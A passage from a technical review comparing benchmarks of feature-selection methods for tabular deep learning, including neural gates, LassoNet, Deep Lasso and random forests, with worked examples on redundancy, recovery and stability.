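Some of the neural scores depend heavily on the training settings. In the 2023 version of the benchmark, Passemiers and colleagues used a penalty on the network's weights a thousand times stronger than in the published version. DeepPINK, a network that compares inputs with their knockoffs, found none of the seven causes in the 2023 version and one in the published version. The softmax gates scored 30.0% on the largest combined problem in 2023 and 40.3% in the published version, but the sigmoid gates' 2023 score on XOR, 67.4%, was higher than their published one. The scores of random forests and LassoNet didn't change.

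Passemiers and colleagues ranked the methods on eleven existing datasets by how well a random forest predicted from the selected inputs. Selection with random forests had the best average rank (6.3), followed by LassoNet (7.2), gradients multiplied by the inputs (7.5), removing inputs from the trained network (7.6) and sigmoid gates (7.8). Softmax gates averaged 12.7, TreeSHAP 14.0, mRMR 14.4, FSNet 15.5 and the Concrete Autoencoder 15.8.

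These ranks exaggerate small differences. On six of the datasets, the methods kept half the inputs and produced nearly identical results. On handwritten digits, for example, every method that finished scored between 0.992 and 0.997. Methods that took more than three days received the lowest rank, as mRMR did on two datasets. The largest informative gap was on MADELON, although that dataset is itself artificial. Random forests scored 0.965 there, LassoNet 0.950 and sigmoid gates 0.697.

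### Noise, corrupted copies and products

*A Performance-Driven Benchmark for Feature Selection in Tabular Deep Learning* (Cherepanova, Levin and colleagues, 2023) started from 12 real datasets and added three kinds of extra inputs: random noise, noisy copies of original inputs, and products of two original inputs. Each method selected as many inputs as the original dataset had, and a new neural network was then trained on those inputs.

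Noise inputs are irrelevant, while corrupted copies and products of inputs are redundant. A corrupted copy is informative by itself but adds nothing once the original is known. A product adds nothing once both of its factors are known, but it can make the network's task easier. If the target depends on x₁x₂, a column containing x₁x₂ turns the interaction into a simple effect of one input. Choosing the product over its factors is therefore not a mistake, so Cherepanova and colleagues judge the selection by the accuracy of the new network.

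The table gives each method's average rank among the nine competing methods when three quarters of the inputs were extras and the new model was an ordinary feed-forward network. Lower ranks are better.

| Method | Noise | Corrupted copies | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Lasso | 2.33 | 1.42 | 2.17 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 2.08 | 2.58 | 5.00 |
| Random forest | 2.91 | 4.92 | 5.08 |
| F-test on each input | 2.50 | 7.50 | 7.25 |
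| Lasso | 4.33 | 5.00 | 3.67 |
| Lasso on first-layer weights | 4.41 | 3.25 | 3.33 |
| Adaptive version of the same | 4.33 | 4.92 | 2.67 |
| LassoNet | 4.75 | 4.33 | 4.83 |
| No selection | 7.41 | 7.58 | 4.92 |

The F-test, which measures each input's individual association with the target, was among the best methods at removing noise but among the worst at handling redundancy. Suppose one input has a correlation of 0.6 with the target and a second, independent input has a correlation of 0.3. A copy of the first input with added noise of equal variance still has a correlation of 0.6/√2 ≈ 0.42 with the target. The F-test therefore ranks the copy above the second input, although only the second input adds new information. Several such copies would push the second input off the list of selected inputs.

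Deep Lasso, which Cherepanova and colleagues introduced, did best with both kinds of redundant extra features. During training it penalises the gradient of the loss with respect to each input, and afterwards it scores the input by the size of that gradient. Like the sensitivity scores described earlier, that gradient depends on every layer of the network. Although LassoNet succeeded with XOR, it ranked last among the selection methods when the extra features were noise, and in the middle when they were redundant.

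When the extra inputs were products, using every input outperformed several of the selection methods. On eye-movement data, a network given every input had an accuracy of 63.0% when the extras were products and 50.2% when they were noise. Ranks can also obscure serious failures. On a dataset with 1,000 kinds of object, the inputs that XGBoost chose from the products gave an accuracy of 45.9%, compared with 95.2% without selection.

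In *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation*, Ebiele, Bendechache and Brennan (2026) object that Cherepanova and colleagues tuned random forests and XGBoost over narrower ranges than an earlier comparison had, and left out strong tree methods such as CatBoost. This could have favoured Deep Lasso. They also object that the tree methods only selected inputs for neural networks and made no predictions, but that is a reasonable design for a benchmark of selection methods.

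### Later comparisons

Wydmański and Śmieja added stochastic gates and their own method, AutoNFS, to this benchmark, using 11 of the datasets and adding enough extra features to make up half of the inputs. Among 14 methods, stochastic gates had an average rank of 12.9 when the extra features were noise, 11.6 when they were corrupted copies and 8.7 when they were products. AutoNFS ranked first in all three settings, with average ranks of 3.3, 2.3 and 4.4.

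Stochastic gates probably did poorly more because of how they were set up than because random gates are weak in general, since AutoNFS also uses gates with independent noise. Stochastic gates ran out of memory on two datasets, which lowered their rank. On the other nine, they performed much like a network without feature selection. With products, the two results differed by at most 0.001 on five of the nine datasets, which suggests that most of the gates may have stayed open.

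Unlike the older methods, AutoNFS could set the number of inputs to keep. In the test with corrupted copies, it kept 28 inputs on a dataset that originally had 90, while the older methods had to keep 90. AutoNFS selected no corrupted copies in these tests, but keeping fewer inputs also means fewer chances to select one.

Stochastic gates looked much better in *RelChaNet* (Zimmer, 2024), which compares a new neural method with results from an earlier study. With only 25 inputs selected, they reached 97.0% accuracy on photographs of objects, compared with 92.7% for LassoNet and 24.7% for the Fisher score, a filter that rates each input separately. The Fisher score probably chose many neighbouring pixels with much the same information. On smartphone sensor data, LassoNet outperformed stochastic gates, 93.0% to 87.5%.

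On prostate cancer data, the Fisher score reached 90.5% accuracy and stochastic gates reached 85.7%. The accuracies on this dataset are multiples of 1/21, so the test set apparently had 21 patients and the gap between the two methods is one patient.

*SelectArena* (Schäfer, Matus and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent benchmark, tested 15 established methods on 71 real datasets with five kinds of predictive model. It included no gate-based methods. Random forests, single decision trees, mutual information and the F-test led to the most accurate predictions. Methods that add or remove inputs one at a time did badly, partly because of a one-hour limit, and one of them failed to finish in up to 47% of its runs.

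The choice of selection method mattered more than the choice of model. With a modern pretrained model for tabular data, the best and worst selection methods were 15.8 percentage points apart in their improvement over random selection. For any one selection method, the gap between the best and worst models was at most 5.4 points.

*SelectArena* raises the standard for new gate methods, since simple filters and tree-based scores work well on ordinary data, but it can't show whether gates meet that standard. Most of the evidence for gates still comes from smaller tests, often run by the people who designed the method.

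Tests in papers that propose a new method tend to favour that method. Ebiele and colleagues examined 28 studies of filters and found that the new methods beat every competitor on an average of 78% of the datasets. The average was 100% for studies from before 2010, which used a mean of 3.4 datasets, and 68.5% for studies from the 2020s, which used a mean of 11. These percentages describe each study's most favourable configuration and cover only filters, but researchers who propose neural methods have the same incentives.

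### Accuracy, recovery and stability

A small example shows how the usual criteria disagree when inputs are correlated. Suppose x₁ and x₃ are independent with variance 1, x₂ is an exact copy of x₁, and the target is x₁ + x₃. The benchmark's designer counts x₁ and x₃ as the relevant inputs. Four methods each select two inputs. Stability is the average overlap between two runs, calculated as in the MinShap tests.

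| Selection | Variance explained | Relevant inputs recovered | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always x₁ and x₃ | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Always x₂ and x₃ | 100% | 50% | 1 |
| x₃ and a random choice of x₁ or x₂ | 100% | 75% | 0.67 |
| Always x₁ and x₂ | 50% | 50% | 1 |

The first three methods allow equally good predictions, so accuracy doesn't show that the choice between x₁ and x₂ is arbitrary. The second and fourth methods get the same recovery score, although the second selected a harmless substitute and the fourth lost half of the signal. No method could reliably get a perfect recovery score here, because the data do not distinguish x₁ from x₂.

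Real datasets rarely come with a list of relevant inputs, so Schäfer and colleagues add columns of noise and measure validity, the share of selected inputs that come from the original data. A method based on Markov blankets scored below random selection. They suggest this may be because it removes redundant inputs. Suppose a dataset has 12 real inputs, six of them redundant, and six noise columns, and each method must select ten. A method that drops the redundant inputs selects the other six real ones and has to fill the remaining four places with noise, so its validity is 60%, compared with an average of 67% for random selection.

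The F-test had some of the highest validity and stability in *SelectArena*, and Schäfer and colleagues recommend it when interpretation is the goal. That recommendation is risky for correlated inputs because the noise in their test is independent of everything else. The F-test also did well with independent noise in the benchmark by Cherepanova and colleagues, but it ranked near the bottom when they used corrupted copies of inputs instead. It would also miss both inputs in an XOR interaction.

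When a method selects different features on different runs, the features may be redundant, but the instability alone doesn't prove it. *You Only Train Once* (2025) describes a neural method that selects 64 genes from 10,000. Three runs with different starting points and data splits selected partly different genes, which the paper attributes to correlations among genes. It reports an overlap more than a thousand times larger than expected by chance. However, three random lists of 64 genes would share only 0.003 genes on average, so three genes common to all the lists would be enough for that claim. Checking whether the genes that differ between runs are close substitutes, and whether the lists predict equally well, would test the explanation better.

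A selection method can be stable and still choose the wrong inputs. In simulations for *A Stable Lasso* (2025), the inputs were strongly correlated, and each relevant input was in a group with 199 irrelevant ones. One version of the adaptive lasso selected nearly the same inputs every time, but most of them were wrong.

Recovery and stability scores are fairer when they are computed on groups of correlated inputs instead of single inputs. If a list counts as having found x₁ when it contains either x₁ or x₂, the first three methods in the table all score 100% for recovery and 1 for stability, while the fourth still recovers only half. The benchmark designer has to decide how strongly two inputs must be correlated to count as substitutes. At a correlation of 0.9, whether they count depends on how much accuracy a user is willing to lose.
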